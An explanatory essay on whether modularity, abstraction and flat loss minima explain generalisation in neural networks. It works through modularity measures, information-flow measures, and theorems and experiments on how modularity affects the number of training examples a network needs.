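# Modularity, abstraction and flat minima as formal explanations of generalisation in neural networks

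## What is claimed about modules, abstraction and generalisation?

A neural network generalises when it succeeds on examples that were not in its training data. The network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, most of which set how strongly one artificial neuron affects another. Training changes the parameters step by step to reduce a measure of error, called the loss. Nobody has a complete theory of why trained networks generalise so often. One proposed explanation is that the network consists of modules, which are parts that do separate jobs. Another is that it forms abstractions, which are summaries of the input that leave out irrelevant detail. A third is that training ends in a flat region of the loss, where small changes to the parameters barely change the loss. Many researchers suspect that these properties are linked, though much of the argument for this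 is still informal.

### The memorising network

As an example, suppose a network receives a photograph of one object and reports the object's shape and colour. Ten shapes and ten colours give a hundred combinations, and each has unlimited possible photographs because lighting, position and background vary. The training loss is the average error on the photographs in the training set. The population loss is the expected error on a new photograph from the same source. The training procedure can compute only the training loss, but the network's users care about its errors on new photographs.

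A network generalises in-distribution when its population loss is low. Photographs taken with a different camera or under tinted light test out-of-distribution generalisation, because they come from a different source than the training data. Compositional generalisation is success on new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a network trained on red cubes and blue spheres, but no blue cubes, has to handle a blue cube correctly. A proof about one of these abilities may not apply to the others.

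A low training loss guarantees very little about the population loss. A network with enough parameters can fit every training example exactly, and a setting of the parameters that does this is called an interpolator. Some interpolators are useless on new examples, and it is easy to build one. For any n different training photographs, there is a weighted sum of pixel values that differs for each photograph, which places them at n separate points along a line. The next layer consists of simple units that each output zero up to some threshold and then rise in a straight line. Fewer than n of these units, plus a constant, can trace a jagged line through any n chosen heights at those points. With one jagged line for the shape answers and another for the colour answers, the network returns the recorded answers for every training photograph. For any other photograph, it returns whatever values the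 jagged lines happen to take.

A network that memorises its training photographs would fit them just as well if their labels had been shuffled. Another network that fits the same photographs perfectly might detect shape and colour. Both have zero training loss, so an explanation of generalisation has to rest on some other difference between them.

### Modules, abstractions and minima

A module is a part of a network that interacts strongly within itself and weakly with the rest. In the example, one cluster of neurons might work out the shape and another the colour, with few connections between them. *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026) uses nearly the same definition for all kinds of systems, including brains and machines. Modularity is the degree to which a network divides up in this way. It is structural if one judges by the weights and functional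 if one judges by what the parts compute. How to measure either is a separate problem.

An abstraction is a summary of the input that keeps what matters for a class of questions and drops the rest. For questions about shape, "cube" is a good summary of a photograph because it keeps the shape and drops the colour, lighting and position. The memorising network instead computes a weighted sum of pixels that keeps every training photograph distinct from the others, so it forms no such summary.

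Flatness is a matter of geometry. Picture the loss as a height above the space of all parameter settings. A minimum is a setting from which no small change lowers the loss. With one parameter, the second derivative of the loss at the minimum gives the curvature of the valley, and a small curvature means a wide valley. With many parameters, the second derivatives form a matrix H, the Hessian. If δ is a small change to the parameters, the loss rises by approximately

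½ δᵀHδ.

The eigenvectors of H are the principal directions of the valley, and the eigenvalues are the curvatures along them. If two parameters a and b affect the colour report only through their sum, raising a and lowering b by the same amount doesn't change the report, so H has an eigenvalue of zero in that direction.

Sharpness is how fast the loss rises around a minimum, usually measured here by the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of its eigenvalues. The trace is proportional to the average rise in loss when every parameter receives a small, independent random change of the same typical size. "Broad" can also refer to the volume of parameter settings with a loss below some threshold. The two measures can disagree, so a claim about breadth needs to specify which one it uses. For example, a minimum with curvatures 1 and 1 has a trace of 2, while one with curvatures 4 and 0.01 has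 a trace of 4.01. The second is sharper by trace, but its area below any small threshold is five times as large, because that area is proportional to one over the square root of the product of the curvatures.

### The informal chain

The suggestion that all of these belong together was presented clearly on LessWrong, an online forum where many researchers in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) post unfinished work. The project *Selection Theorems: Modularity* began there in 2022, out of a research camp, with the alignment researcher John Wentworth as mentor. *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* (Wentworth, 2022) used it to illustrate the kind of intuitive story a project should start from. In this story, two modules each have a lot going on inside, but only a narrow interface joins them, so there should be many ways to change the inside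 of a module without changing what it passes on. Such changes do not affect the network's performance, so a modular network should have many free directions in parameter space. Wentworth thought the story far too abstract to look for directly in a trained network, and held that most of the work lay in finding definitions under which the argument is correct.

A reader objected that a network of one big module seems to have just as much freedom. Another commenter half agreed, and offered a less direct intuition that modularity seems connected to abstraction, abstraction to generality, and generality to breadth in parameter space. The commenter reasoned that modules output only small summaries of what goes on inside them, and that the available calculations, which seem to be those in *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, tied breadth to dropping as much information about the input as possible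 while still getting the right answer.

The commenter was probably Lucius Bushnaq, a member of the project. The commenter promised a post on orthogonal features for readers unfamiliar with Hilbert space, and *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features* (McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq) gave such an account in August 2022.

To prove a link, we need to know its direction, which "connected to" doesn't specify. The three links, together with two shortcuts people often take across them, divide into ten claims.

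| Link | One direction | The converse |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity and abstraction | Modular networks form abstractions | Networks that form abstractions are modular |
| Abstraction and generalisation | Networks that drop irrelevant information generalise | Networks that generalise have dropped irrelevant information |
| Generalisation and breadth | Networks that generalise lie in broad regions | Networks in broad regions generalise |
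| Modularity and generalisation | Modular networks generalise | Networks that generalise are modular |
| Modularity and breadth | Modular networks lie in broad regions | Networks in broad regions are modular |

The commenter wanted to explain why modularity leads to breadth, and reasoned that modularity leads to abstraction, abstraction to generality, and generality to breadth. Interest in flat minima rests on the converse of the last step, that breadth leads to generality. McDougall and colleagues mention a hypothesis that the broader the region, the more likely the network is to handle new data. The commenter's chain can't be used to show that modular networks generalise because they lie in broad regions, since it derives breadth from generality. That argument would need an independent route from modularity to breadth. A later forum post, *Why I stopped being into basin broadness*, describes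 enthusiasm for the flatness hypothesis as a fashion that has mostly passed.

The first step also needs more support. Salatiello argues that modules receive only the information relevant to their function, so irrelevant variation does not disturb them. This describes a good module, but defining modules by strong and weak connections does not guarantee it. A cluster of neurons could pass on only the average brightness of the photograph, a single number that is almost useless for naming a shape. A narrow interface can also carry a lot of information, since one real number of unlimited precision can encode an entire photograph. An argument that narrow interfaces lose information therefore needs an assumption about noise or precision.

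Modularity is the case where people most often confuse two claims, that modular networks generalise well and that networks that generalise well are modular. Salatiello holds that modularity supports strong generalisation in humans and should guide the design of machines. *Regularization causes modularity causes generalization*, a LessWrong post labelled exploratory by its author, claims that modular networks generalise better, and the author adds in the comments that selecting for generalisation therefore selects for modularity. This is right as a statement about frequencies. If modular networks generalise more often than others do, they are more common among networks that generalise than among networks in general, but they can still be rare. Suppose that one in a thousand of the networks that fit the training data is modular, that 90 per cent of the modular ones generalise, and that 10 per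 cent of the others do. Modular networks then make up about 0.9 per cent of the networks that generalise, which is about nine times their share before selection.

The same post also switches between success on related tasks and success on held-out data from the original task, though these are different abilities. In a comment, Bushnaq reported a contrary impression, not based on measurement, that many early networks mixed everything together and still achieved lower loss than designs with a specialised part for each subtask. Bushnaq thought this might change once robustness counted as well as loss.

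None of the ten claims mentions the training procedure, so even if modular networks generalise well, training might never find one. To connect the claims to training, McDougall and colleagues suggest that gradient descent, the standard method of reducing the loss step by step, probably reaches a broad region more easily than a narrow one. This is an additional claim that needs its own evidence.

### Kinds of result

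The formal results on these claims differ in what they can establish. A simplified version of the example shows how. The learner receives two codes instead of a photograph, one for the shape and one for the colour, and must learn the name that goes with each.

Suppose a learner keeps one table for ten shapes and another for ten colours, and the right shape name depends only on the shape code and the right colour name only on the colour code. Then ten training examples in which every shape and every colour appears once determine the answers for all hundred combinations. This theorem gives sufficient conditions. It does not establish whether a network trained on photographs ever develops two such tables, or whether a network without them would do as well.

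The jagged-line network from earlier can be built as two unconnected halves, one for shape answers and one for colour answers. It is then as modular as a network can be, but it still only memorises. This counterexample disproves the claim that every modular network generalises, but it is no evidence about how often modular networks fail to generalise, or whether training would ever produce this one.

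A different task gives a lower bound. Someone tosses a coin to mark each of the hundred combinations "keep" or "discard", and the learner has to predict the marks. After seeing the marks for m combinations, the learner has no information about the other 100 − m and will on average get half of them wrong. Its expected error over all hundred is therefore at least (100 − m)/200, so an expected error of 5 per cent requires at least ninety combinations. This is a lower bound on sample complexity, the number of training examples needed to reach a given population loss. It applies to every possible learner, but only when the marks are random. Ten examples were enough in the earlier task, where shape and colour have separate names.

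In a simple case of the No Free Lunch theorem, every learner does equally badly on the combinations it has not seen, when averaged over all ways of labelling them, however many resources it uses. Salatiello infers from the theorem that designers should build modules for specific problems instead of monolithic networks. The theorem does imply that a learner needs assumptions that suit its problem, but it gives no advantage to modules because it covers modular and monolithic learners alike. Any proof in favour of modularity must therefore assume something about the task.

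Heuristic derivations are looser calculations in which some steps are exact and others are guesses. They are useful mainly for suggesting what theorem to look for, and they are easy to get wrong. Bushnaq once questioned an argument that seemed to treat a larger Hessian determinant (the product of the curvatures) as a sign of a broader peak, when it indicates a narrower one.

The derivation by McDougall and colleagues is a fair specimen. It starts from a network that fits its training data perfectly. For a single output f and squared error, each entry of the Hessian is then, up to a constant factor, a sum over the training examples of

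(∂f/∂θⱼ)(∂f/∂θₖ),

where θⱼ and θₖ are two of the parameters. McDougall and colleagues treat these derivatives as the network's features. In their small example, f(x) = θ₀ + θ₁x + θ₂cos x, the features are 1, x and cos x. If some features are combinations of others on the training data, the Hessian has eigenvalues of zero and the minimum has flat directions, at least to second order. If the features are small, so are the curvatures.

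This calculation is sound within its assumptions. A commenter pointed out that it treats the output as a single number and that the simple form of the Hessian depends on the choice of loss. More seriously, the commenter asked what a "feature" is, beyond an entry in a list of derivatives, and noted that the example is linear in its parameters. In a real network, the derivatives depend on the parameters. McDougall and colleagues suggest that they may have found the precise notion of "generality" that matters for breadth. But the formula sums only over the training examples, so the step from breadth to population loss still needs a separate proof.

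## Can modularity in a network be defined and measured?

A module can be described as a set of parts that interact strongly with each other and weakly with the rest of the network, but this doesn't specify what the parts are or what counts as interaction. Researchers have specified these in several ways, and every proposal so far has counterexamples.

Salatiello gives a formal definition for machine-learning models. A model f is modular if there are modules m₁, …, m_M and a function φ such that

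f(x) = φ(m₁(x), m₂(x), …, m_M(x)).

Usually a routing function decides which modules are active for a given input, and an aggregation function combines their outputs, often as a weighted sum. This is a convenient way to describe a network that an engineer has designed in pieces. But it can't test whether a trained network is modular, because any f satisfies the equation if m₁ is f itself, m₂ always outputs zero, and φ returns the output of m₁. The definition also doesn't come in degrees, so it can't rank one network as more modular than another.

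### Counting connections

Graph theory offers a measure that does come in degrees, the Q score. Treat the neurons as points and the connections as links, and choose a way of dividing the neurons into groups. Then

Q = (1/2m) Σᵢⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m) δ(gᵢ, gⱼ).

Here Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between neurons i and j, kᵢ is the total strength of all links at neuron i, and m is the total strength of all links in the network. The last factor is 1 if i and j are in the same group and 0 otherwise. The term kᵢkⱼ/2m is the expected strength between i and j if the links were rewired at random while each neuron kept its total. So Q is the share of link strength that falls inside the groups, minus the share expected there under random rewiring. Putting every neuron in one group gives a Q of zero. The network's score is the highest Q of any division.

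For example, suppose a network has two layers of four neurons. Neurons a₁ and a₂ each connect to b₁ and b₂, and a₃ and a₄ each connect to b₃ and b₄, which makes two clusters. There is also one stray connection from a₁ to b₃. Every connection has weight 1, so the total strength is 9, of which 8 lies inside the clusters. Each cluster has half of the connection ends, so chance would put ¼ + ¼ = ½ of the strength inside. Q is therefore 8/9 − 1/2, or about 0.39, and it cannot exceed 0.5 for two clusters.

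Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) used a related measure, the normalised cut or n-cut, in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*. They divided the strength of the links leaving each cluster by the total strength of the links at its neurons, then added up the results. In the example this gives 1/9 + 1/9, or about 0.22. A lower n-cut means a more modular network. Dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters gives, roughly, the share of connection strength that runs between clusters.

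Filan and colleagues trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons to classify handwritten digits, and deleted 90 per cent of the weights during a final phase of training. They then used an algorithm to look for the best division into twelve clusters, and the average n-cut was 8.88. This score could partly result from having a few large weights and many zeros, so they also shuffled the weights within each layer, 50 times per network. The shuffled networks averaged 9.18, and each of the five trained networks scored lower than all 50 of its own shuffles. The difference is consistent but small. About 74 per cent of the connection strength crosses between clusters in the trained networks, against about 77 per cent in the shuffled ones. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of this work, describes trained networks as "still rather monolithic in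 an absolute sense".

A low n-cut is no sign of generalisation, because networks that have only memorised noise can have one too. Filan and colleagues trained ten networks on 3,000 images of random pixels with random labels, which they could learn only by memorising. All ten memorised them perfectly. Their average n-cut was 8.75, about the same as for networks trained on real digits, and each network had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffles. With 60,000 images, too many to memorise, the networks were no more clusterable than their shuffles. The memorising network built by hand earlier showed only that a modular network can fail to generalise, whereas this experiment shows that ordinary training can produce such a network.

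### Why weights mislead

Both measures use only the weights, which are a poor guide to what passes along a connection. In the eight-neuron example, b₃ might output zero unless its input reaches a threshold that it never reaches. The stray connection from a₁ to b₃ would then have no effect. Raising its weight from 1 to 10, with the threshold still out of reach, would not change the function the network computes. But for the same two clusters, the n-cut would rise from 0.22 to 1.11 and Q would fall from 0.39 to −0.06. The division with the highest Q would now put a₁ and b₃ in one module, although no signal ever passes through b₃. Filan and colleagues leave the biases, which set these thresholds, out of their graph, so their measure has the same defect. Two large weights whose effects always cancel would cause a similar problem.

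Live neurons have a version of this problem too. If a neuron's output is zero up to a threshold and then rises linearly, multiplying its incoming weights and bias by a positive number c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's function unchanged but can change the n-cut. When Filan and colleagues added a reward for clusterability to training, it would have favoured such rescalings, which they note do not make the network more modular in any real sense. They prevented this by resetting the size of each hidden neuron's incoming weights after every step. That works as a convention, but a theorem that assumes a high Q or a low n-cut would still be partly about which of many equivalent sets of weights was chosen to represent the network.

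### Counting bits

If weights are the wrong thing to count, we could try to count the information that parts of the network exchange. The obvious candidate is mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one variable reveals about another. For the activity of two parts B and C it is

I(B;C) = Σ p(b,c) log₂ [p(b,c) / (p(b)p(c))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values b and c.

Mutual information fails badly as a measure of modularity in a network, because all the parts receive the same input. The memorising network described earlier has two unconnected halves, one for shape and one for colour. Each half computes a weighted sum of pixels that is different for every training photograph. With 1,024 equally likely photographs, the sum in one half determines which photograph was shown, and therefore the sum in the other half. The mutual information between the halves is 10 bits, the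 maximum possible, even though they exchange nothing. *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) rejects mutual information and several related measures as general measures of causal strength.

Discounting the information that B and C both get from the input doesn't solve this problem, because it discounts all the information they share. In an ordinary network without randomness, the input determines the activity of every neuron. Once we know the photograph, B's activity gives us no further information about C's, even if C relies on B for a long calculation that C can't do itself.

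Members of the LessWrong modularity project therefore proposed to intervene. Run the network on the training data, but overwrite the activity of B with values that have nothing to do with the current input, and see how C responds. Write p(c | do(b)) for the distribution of C when we force B to take the value b. The measure is

I(B→C) = Σ_b p(b) Σ_c p(c | do(b)) log₂ [p(c | do(b)) / q(c)],

where q(c) is the average of p(c | do(b)) over the values of b. Suppose the input is a fair coin and both B and C copy it directly. Their mutual information is 1 bit. Forcing B to show heads does nothing to C, so the new measure gives 0. If C copies B instead, C follows every forced value and the measure gives 1 bit. Both answers are right.

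The proposers said they had no proof that this is the correct measure. They based it on intuition and had checked it only on a thought experiment with coins. They were least sure which values to force on B, and suggested starting with the values B normally takes, at their normal frequencies. They also did not know how to handle parts that span several layers and pass information both ways.

Ay and Polani had already defined a quantity with the same formula, called information flow, in 2008. *Unsupervised Causal Binary Concepts Discovery with VAE for Black-box Model Explanation* (2021) uses it to measure how much a learned representation affects a classifier's output. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) confirms the property that matters here, that information flow excludes any relationship due only to a shared cause.

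But information flow can also miss real communication. Suppose C receives one bit from B and another, set by a fair coin flip, straight from the input, and outputs whether the two differ. C then outputs "different" half of the time whatever value we force on B, so the information flow from B to C is zero, even though C needs B's bit to compute its output. Holding the input bit fixed by a second intervention recovers the missing bit of flow. *Direct and Indirect Effects* describes a conditional version of the measure that does this, but it requires deciding what to hold fixed in each case.

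Another difficulty is that information flow can't be expected to obey the chain rule that holds for ordinary mutual information, as *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) points out. Under that rule, the information that two neurons together give about a third is the information from one, plus what the other adds once we know the first. Without it, the flow across a module's boundary is not a sum of contributions from the module's neurons, and we have to intervene on whole groups of neurons at once. The paper derives a measure that does obey the chain rule, but leaves its extension to more general causal networks to be worked out.

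Even a perfect measure of exchange would not be enough to define a modularity score. The LessWrong project sketched a score computed by measuring the exchange across every split of the network into two groups, taking the split with the least exchange as the modules, and dividing the average exchange by this minimum. A network of 20 neurons already has 524,287 such splits, so the project suggested sampling them. It left open how to correct for very small groups, which naturally send very little. The score is also undefined for two modules that exchange nothing, since the minimum is then zero.

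### Neurons, weights or directions

So far the parts have been groups of neurons, which may be the wrong unit. Suppose a network represents shape by a number s and colour by a number c, but one neuron's activity is s + c and another's is s − c. Each neuron mixes both properties, so no grouping of neurons separates them. But the sum of the two activities depends only on shape and their difference only on colour, so each property has its own direction in activation space. For reasons like this, the LessWrong project considered defining modules as subspaces of activation space, though it described the idea as in its infancy.

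If we can choose any directions for a layer's input and output, every layer that only multiplies its input by a matrix is perfectly modular. The singular value decomposition, a standard result of linear algebra, gives input and output directions in which such a layer splits into separate channels, each carrying a single number. A useful definition would have to restrict the choice, for instance by requiring the same set of perpendicular directions for both the layer that produces an activation and the layer that uses it.

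In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) defined modules by individual weights rather than neurons. They argued that neurons often only carry signals, so two computations can share neurons without sharing any weights. They trained a network on a whole task, froze it, and then learned an on/off switch for every weight so that as few weights as possible stayed on while the network still did one chosen subtask. The weights left on are the module for that subtask.

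In two experiments, networks trained on arithmetic specialised but did not reuse a module where it would have helped. In the first, the network had to compute two sums, a + b and c + d, each modulo 100, with separate inputs and outputs. It learned addition twice, although one adder could have served for both sums. When Csordás and colleagues removed the weights that the first sum needed, a feedforward network's accuracy fell to 20 per cent on that sum but stayed at 94 per cent on the other. In a recurrent network, which processes its input over several time steps, the figures were 2 and 100 per cent. In the second experiment, addition and multiplication shared their inputs and outputs, but the two operations had mostly separate weights in the hidden layers.

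The removal test is important because finding a module by this method proves little on its own. Salatiello cites work showing that a large enough random network contains subnetworks that can solve a task without training. A search over switches could find one of these even if the full network never used it.

### Do structural modules do separate jobs?

Csordás and colleagues looked for functions in networks with no imposed structure. Gabriel Béna and Dan Goodman did the reverse, in experiments that open Béna (2026), *Physical Constraints and Functional Demands Shape Modular Neuromorphic Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis. They built networks from two recurrent modules with every possible connection inside each module and only a fraction p of the possible connections between them. For this design

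Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)).

Each module received one handwritten digit. The correct answer was one of the two digits, and which one depended on whether they had the same parity (both odd or both even). The natural division of labour is for each module to identify its own digit and send the other module a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways. They trained a small extra network to identify each digit from one module's activity, they silenced a module to see which digit the network got wrong more often, and they held one digit fixed to see how similar a module's activity remained. The measures broadly agreed. With 25 neurons per module, networks specialised only weakly even when Q was above 0.4, and specialisation rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum of 0.5.

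This is good evidence that a high Q does not guarantee separate functions, but part of the result reflects how Q is scaled. A score of 0.4 corresponds to p = 0.11, or about 69 connections in each direction here, though the task needs only one bit. A single connection each way gives 0.498. So most of the range that matters for this task lies between 0.4 and 0.5, the top fifth of the scale.

Specialisation was also stronger when neurons or connections were scarce, and it faded when the two digits tended to be the same. If both modules saw both digits, they specialised mainly when each was too small to read both by itself. Specialisation also changed within a single run, so a network doesn't have one fixed degree of functional modularity. With many connections, specialisation dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate.

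In a later chapter of the thesis, Béna let the structure emerge by assigning the neurons of sparse recurrent networks to positions, for example along a line or on a grid, and penalising long connections during training. The networks had to follow a path through a table and apply the operation found at each stop. Compared with matched networks that had a uniform penalty, the five layouts raised Q by 0.03 to 0.13 on average. They also improved accuracy on sequences twice as long as those in training, by 0.6 to 5.6 percentage points. But the clusters hardly became more specialised. On scales from 0 to 1, no average change in specialisation exceeded 0.02, and some were negative.

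The layouts that gained most in Q did not gain most in accuracy, though we might expect them to if the clusters were what helped. Neurons on a line gained the most in Q, 0.13, but only 1.4 points in accuracy, while neurons on a grid gained 0.06 in Q and 5.6 points in accuracy. Five layouts are too few to establish a trend, and Béna leaves open how the penalty on distance improves generalisation.

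## When does a modular network need fewer training examples?

In the earlier example, separate tables for shape and colour cut the number of examples needed from a hundred to ten. With six properties instead of two, a single table would need a million examples, while separate tables would still need only ten. This exponential growth is an example of the curse of dimensionality. Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* that modular networks avoid it in much the same way, and that the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the dimension of the task for a nonmodular network but does not depend on the dimension for a modular one.

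### Where the exponential comes from

Let an input x have d coordinates, and let the correct answer y(x) consist of q numbers. The task is modular if the answer is a sum of K simpler functions,

y(x) = y₁(U₁x) + … + y_K(U_Kx),

where each matrix Uⱼ reduces the d coordinates to b weighted sums of them, with b much smaller than d. A modular network has the same form, with one module for each term. The modules exchange nothing until the network adds up their outputs.

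Boopathy and colleagues calculate the expected error by treating a network as a weighted sum of fixed features, so training changes only the weights. This is a fair approximation for some very wide networks, whose features barely change during training.

A simplified calculation shows how the dimension enters. Suppose the task is a weighted sum of a great many features, which behave like independent Gaussian variables, and the network has only p of them. The n training examples supply N = qn numbers to fit. Let T be the variance in the answers that comes from the features the network lacks. If N is greater than p + 1, least squares gives an expected error on new examples of

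T (N − 1)/(N − p − 1).

No choice of weights can remove T. The fraction arises because the missing features act as noise, and the network partly fits that noise. The fraction is about 2 when there are twice as many training numbers as features, and it becomes very large as N falls towards p. If N is below p, many settings of the weights fit the data exactly. The setting with the smallest weights fails to explain, on average, a share 1 − N/p of the variance that the network's own features could have explained. A low error therefore requires enough features to make T small, and roughly as many training numbers as features.

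A non-modular network needs more features as the number of input dimensions, d, grows. Suppose the features are waves, and an accurate answer needs ten frequencies in each direction. In six dimensions, a network that has to allow for every combination of frequencies needs 10⁶, or a million, features, and so about a million numbers in its training data. A module that uses only one direction needs ten features, so six such modules need sixty. In general, K modules that each use b directions need K × 10ᵇ features, which does not depend on d if K and b are fixed.

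The formula in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* depends even more steeply on the dimension d. Under the paper's assumption about how the variance spreads over the features, the number of features needed for a target error δ grows like δ^(−Ω^d), where Ω is a constant. With δ = 0.1 and Ω = 2, and ignoring other constants, that is 10⁴ features in two dimensions, 10¹⁶ in four and 10²⁵⁶ in eight. This much-faster-than-exponential growth follows from the assumed spread and is not a general fact about nonmodular networks.

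### What the theorem assumes

The most important assumption is that the modules match the task. Suppose the right answer is sin(x₁ + x₂), with both coordinates spread evenly over a full cycle. A single module that receives the sum x₁ + x₂ can learn this from a few examples. A network that adds the outputs of one module for x₁ and another for x₂ is just as modular, but it can never learn the answer, however many examples it gets. The answer averages to zero over x₂ for any fixed x₁, and over x₁ for any fixed x₂, so the best this network can do is output zero every time.

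"Independent of dimension" also needs a qualification. Specifying the b directions a module uses takes db numbers. The proof assumes that p is greater than db, and the guarantee of low error applies when qn is greater than p. The number of examples n must therefore exceed db/q. This bound grows linearly with d, which is still much slower than exponential growth.

A learner without modules needs exponentially many examples if it fits fixed features by least squares, but other learners without modules can avoid this. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite a 2012 result by Stobbe and Krause on functions of yes-or-no inputs that use only k features out of a known list of P. A method that favours solutions with few nonzero weights can learn such functions from about k(log P)⁴ examples. Even if P is 10ᵈ, this number grows only as the fourth power of d. The method may still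 need a lot of computing time, because it may have to search an exponentially long list.

### Finding the modules

Since a mismatched module is useless, Boopathy and colleagues propose a learning rule that looks for the right directions before ordinary training begins. It relies on the idea that a network with the right directions can fit the data with small weights, while one with the wrong directions has to strain. For fixed features, the smallest possible sum of squared weights that fits the training answers y exactly is

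yᵀK⁻¹y,

where K here is a matrix that records how similar each pair of training inputs looks to the modules. Changing the directions changes K, so the rule adjusts them by gradient descent to make this quantity small. The modules then start from those directions, and training on the task proceeds as usual. This is a sensible heuristic, but the sample-complexity theorem does not guarantee that the search will find the right directions.

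Boopathy and colleagues tested the rule on two tasks. In the sine-wave task, the target output is a sum of sine waves, each varying along one direction of the input. In Compositional CIFAR-10, each input combines several small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes, and the network must classify each one. Four photographs have 10,000 possible combinations of classes, but a module that processes one photograph only has to distinguish ten classes. They report that the rule improved generalisation on such tasks, both in and out of distribution.

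The sine-wave measurements of sample complexity are weaker evidence than they look. The target loss is 1.2, but under the fitted theory, a network that always outputs zero has a lower loss of 1.15. The measurements therefore give the amount of data needed to avoid severe overfitting, not the amount needed to learn the waves. Boopathy and colleagues also acknowledge that some dependence on dimension remains in practice.

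Later work from the same laboratory suggests that networks need many training examples to find the modules. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained networks on tasks in which each output depends on only one input. With a suitable penalty during training, the networks developed modules that matched the task, but the number of examples they needed grew exponentially with the number of separate inputs. Networks that had the modules from the start learned from less data and did well far outside the range of their training examples.

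Modular networks do better when the data contain clues to how the task divides. Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure*, studied inputs that fall into separate clusters. The correct output is a function specific to the cluster, plus a shared function that is added in some clusters and subtracted in others, so that it cancels on average. A mixture of experts is a set of small networks plus a router that sends each input to some of them. They proved that it can detect the clusters, while an ordinary network trained by gradient descent cannot. The experts begin to specialise because they start from different random weights. The router then learns to tell the clusters apart in one step, from a batch whose size is proportional to d.

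The number of examples needed here depends on the function's information exponent, k. If we write the function as a sum of Hermite polynomials, a standard family ordered by degree, k is the lowest degree that appears. Simple gradient descent generally needs about d^(k−1) examples. The exponent is low within each cluster and higher for the task as a whole, so using experts reduces the number of examples by a power of d, not by an exponential factor. The proof also relies on a training procedure that few engineers would use, which has four separate phases, trains the layers one at a time and resets the experts' weights in the middle.

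For a generalisation bound in *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models* (2026), the search is unnecessary because each expert has its own dataset, so the problem has already been divided up.

### Why few units need not mean few examples

An older line of work counts units instead of examples. Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep*, considered functions built up from functions of two variables, such as

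f(x₁, …, x₈) = h₇(h₅(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄)), h₆(h₃(x₅, x₆), h₄(x₇, x₈))).

This is a binary tree with d = 8 inputs and d − 1 = 7 small functions. Let m be the smoothness (the number of derivatives that exist and stay within a fixed bound), and let ε be the largest error we accept on any input. A shallow network, with one hidden layer, needs on the order of ε^(−d/m) units to approximate an arbitrary function of d variables this smooth. A deep network with the same tree structure as f needs about (d − 1)ε^(−2/m), because each small function can have its own group of units. For ε = 0.1, d = 8 and m = 2, the shallow network needs 10,000 units and the deep network needs 70, up to constants.

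These constants can be large. In an appendix, *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025) calculates how errors build up when one approximate function feeds into another. Suppose each of three levels adds an error of ε and can magnify the errors it receives by a factor of L. The total error can then reach (1 + L + L²)ε, which is 3ε when L = 1 but 111ε when L = 10. To keep the total at 0.1 when L = 10, each small function would need about 1,110 units instead of 10, and the whole tree would need about 7,770. The theorem of Poggio and colleagues limits this growth by bounding the derivatives of the small functions.

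The figure of 10,000 is for the hardest functions of eight variables, most of which are not trees, so it does not show that every tree is hard for a shallow network. Poggio and colleagues do give separate examples of functions that are hard for one. Large, densely connected deep networks contain the tree as a part, so they can approximate f too, and the result is not evidence against them.

More importantly, the theorem involves no training data. It guarantees that a good network with about 70 units exists, but not that a learner will find it. A counting argument shows what else the learner needs.

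Each unit in the tree has four adjustable numbers, for a total of 280. If the computer stores each number in 32 bits, there are at most 2⁸⁹⁶⁰ such networks. In a yes-or-no version of the task, a network that is wrong more than 5 per cent of the time has a probability below 0.95ⁿ of answering n random examples correctly. With about 121,000 examples, the probability that even one network with an error rate that high gets them all right is under 5 per cent. For the 10,000-unit shallow network, which has 100,000 adjustable numbers, the same argument requires about 43 million examples.

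A network with few units needs few training examples if the learner considers only small networks and finds one that fits. This guarantee doesn't hold for a network with far more parameters than examples, because some of the parameter settings that fit the examples exactly only memorise them.

The learner does not need to know the tree in advance. Eight inputs can be arranged in a balanced binary tree in 315 ways, and allowing for all of them raises the requirement by only about 112 examples. This suggests that the experiments of Qian and colleagues needed exponentially many examples because of the way training searches for modules, since a learner that could try every arrangement would identify the modules from far fewer examples.

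Statistical results on compositional functions rely on a similar idealisation. *New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (2025) shows that the rate at which error falls with more examples depends on the largest number of inputs to any one constituent function, instead of on d. In *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026), Huang, Rosasco and colleagues extend such guarantees to networks with more parameters than examples by limiting the size of the weights instead of their number. Neither result requires the network to be divided into modules.

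This is compatible with the claim that nonmodular networks need exponentially many examples, because the two results concern different learners. Boopathy and colleagues study a nonmodular network with fixed features, while Huang and colleagues study networks that can change their features. The latter's theorem applies to whichever allowed network has the lowest training loss, but it gives no procedure for finding that network.

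The guarantees also vary greatly in strength. Suppose a function of eight inputs is a binary tree whose parts can't magnify errors. In earlier analyses, which limit the number of parameters, the gap between the population loss and its lowest possible value shrinks at a rate of about n^(−1/2), where n is the number of training examples, so halving the gap takes four times as many examples. For an arbitrary function of eight inputs that is equally smooth, the best possible rate is n^(−1/5), and halving the gap takes 32 times as many. The formula of Huang and colleagues gives n^(−1/20) for the tree, which requires about a million times as many. With eight inputs, their guarantee is therefore weaker than one that ignores the tree, and it becomes stronger only at around a hundred inputs. Huang and colleagues note that nobody knows whether their rates are the best possible. They prove upper bounds,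 so the networks may need fewer examples than the formula implies.

### Compositional sparsity

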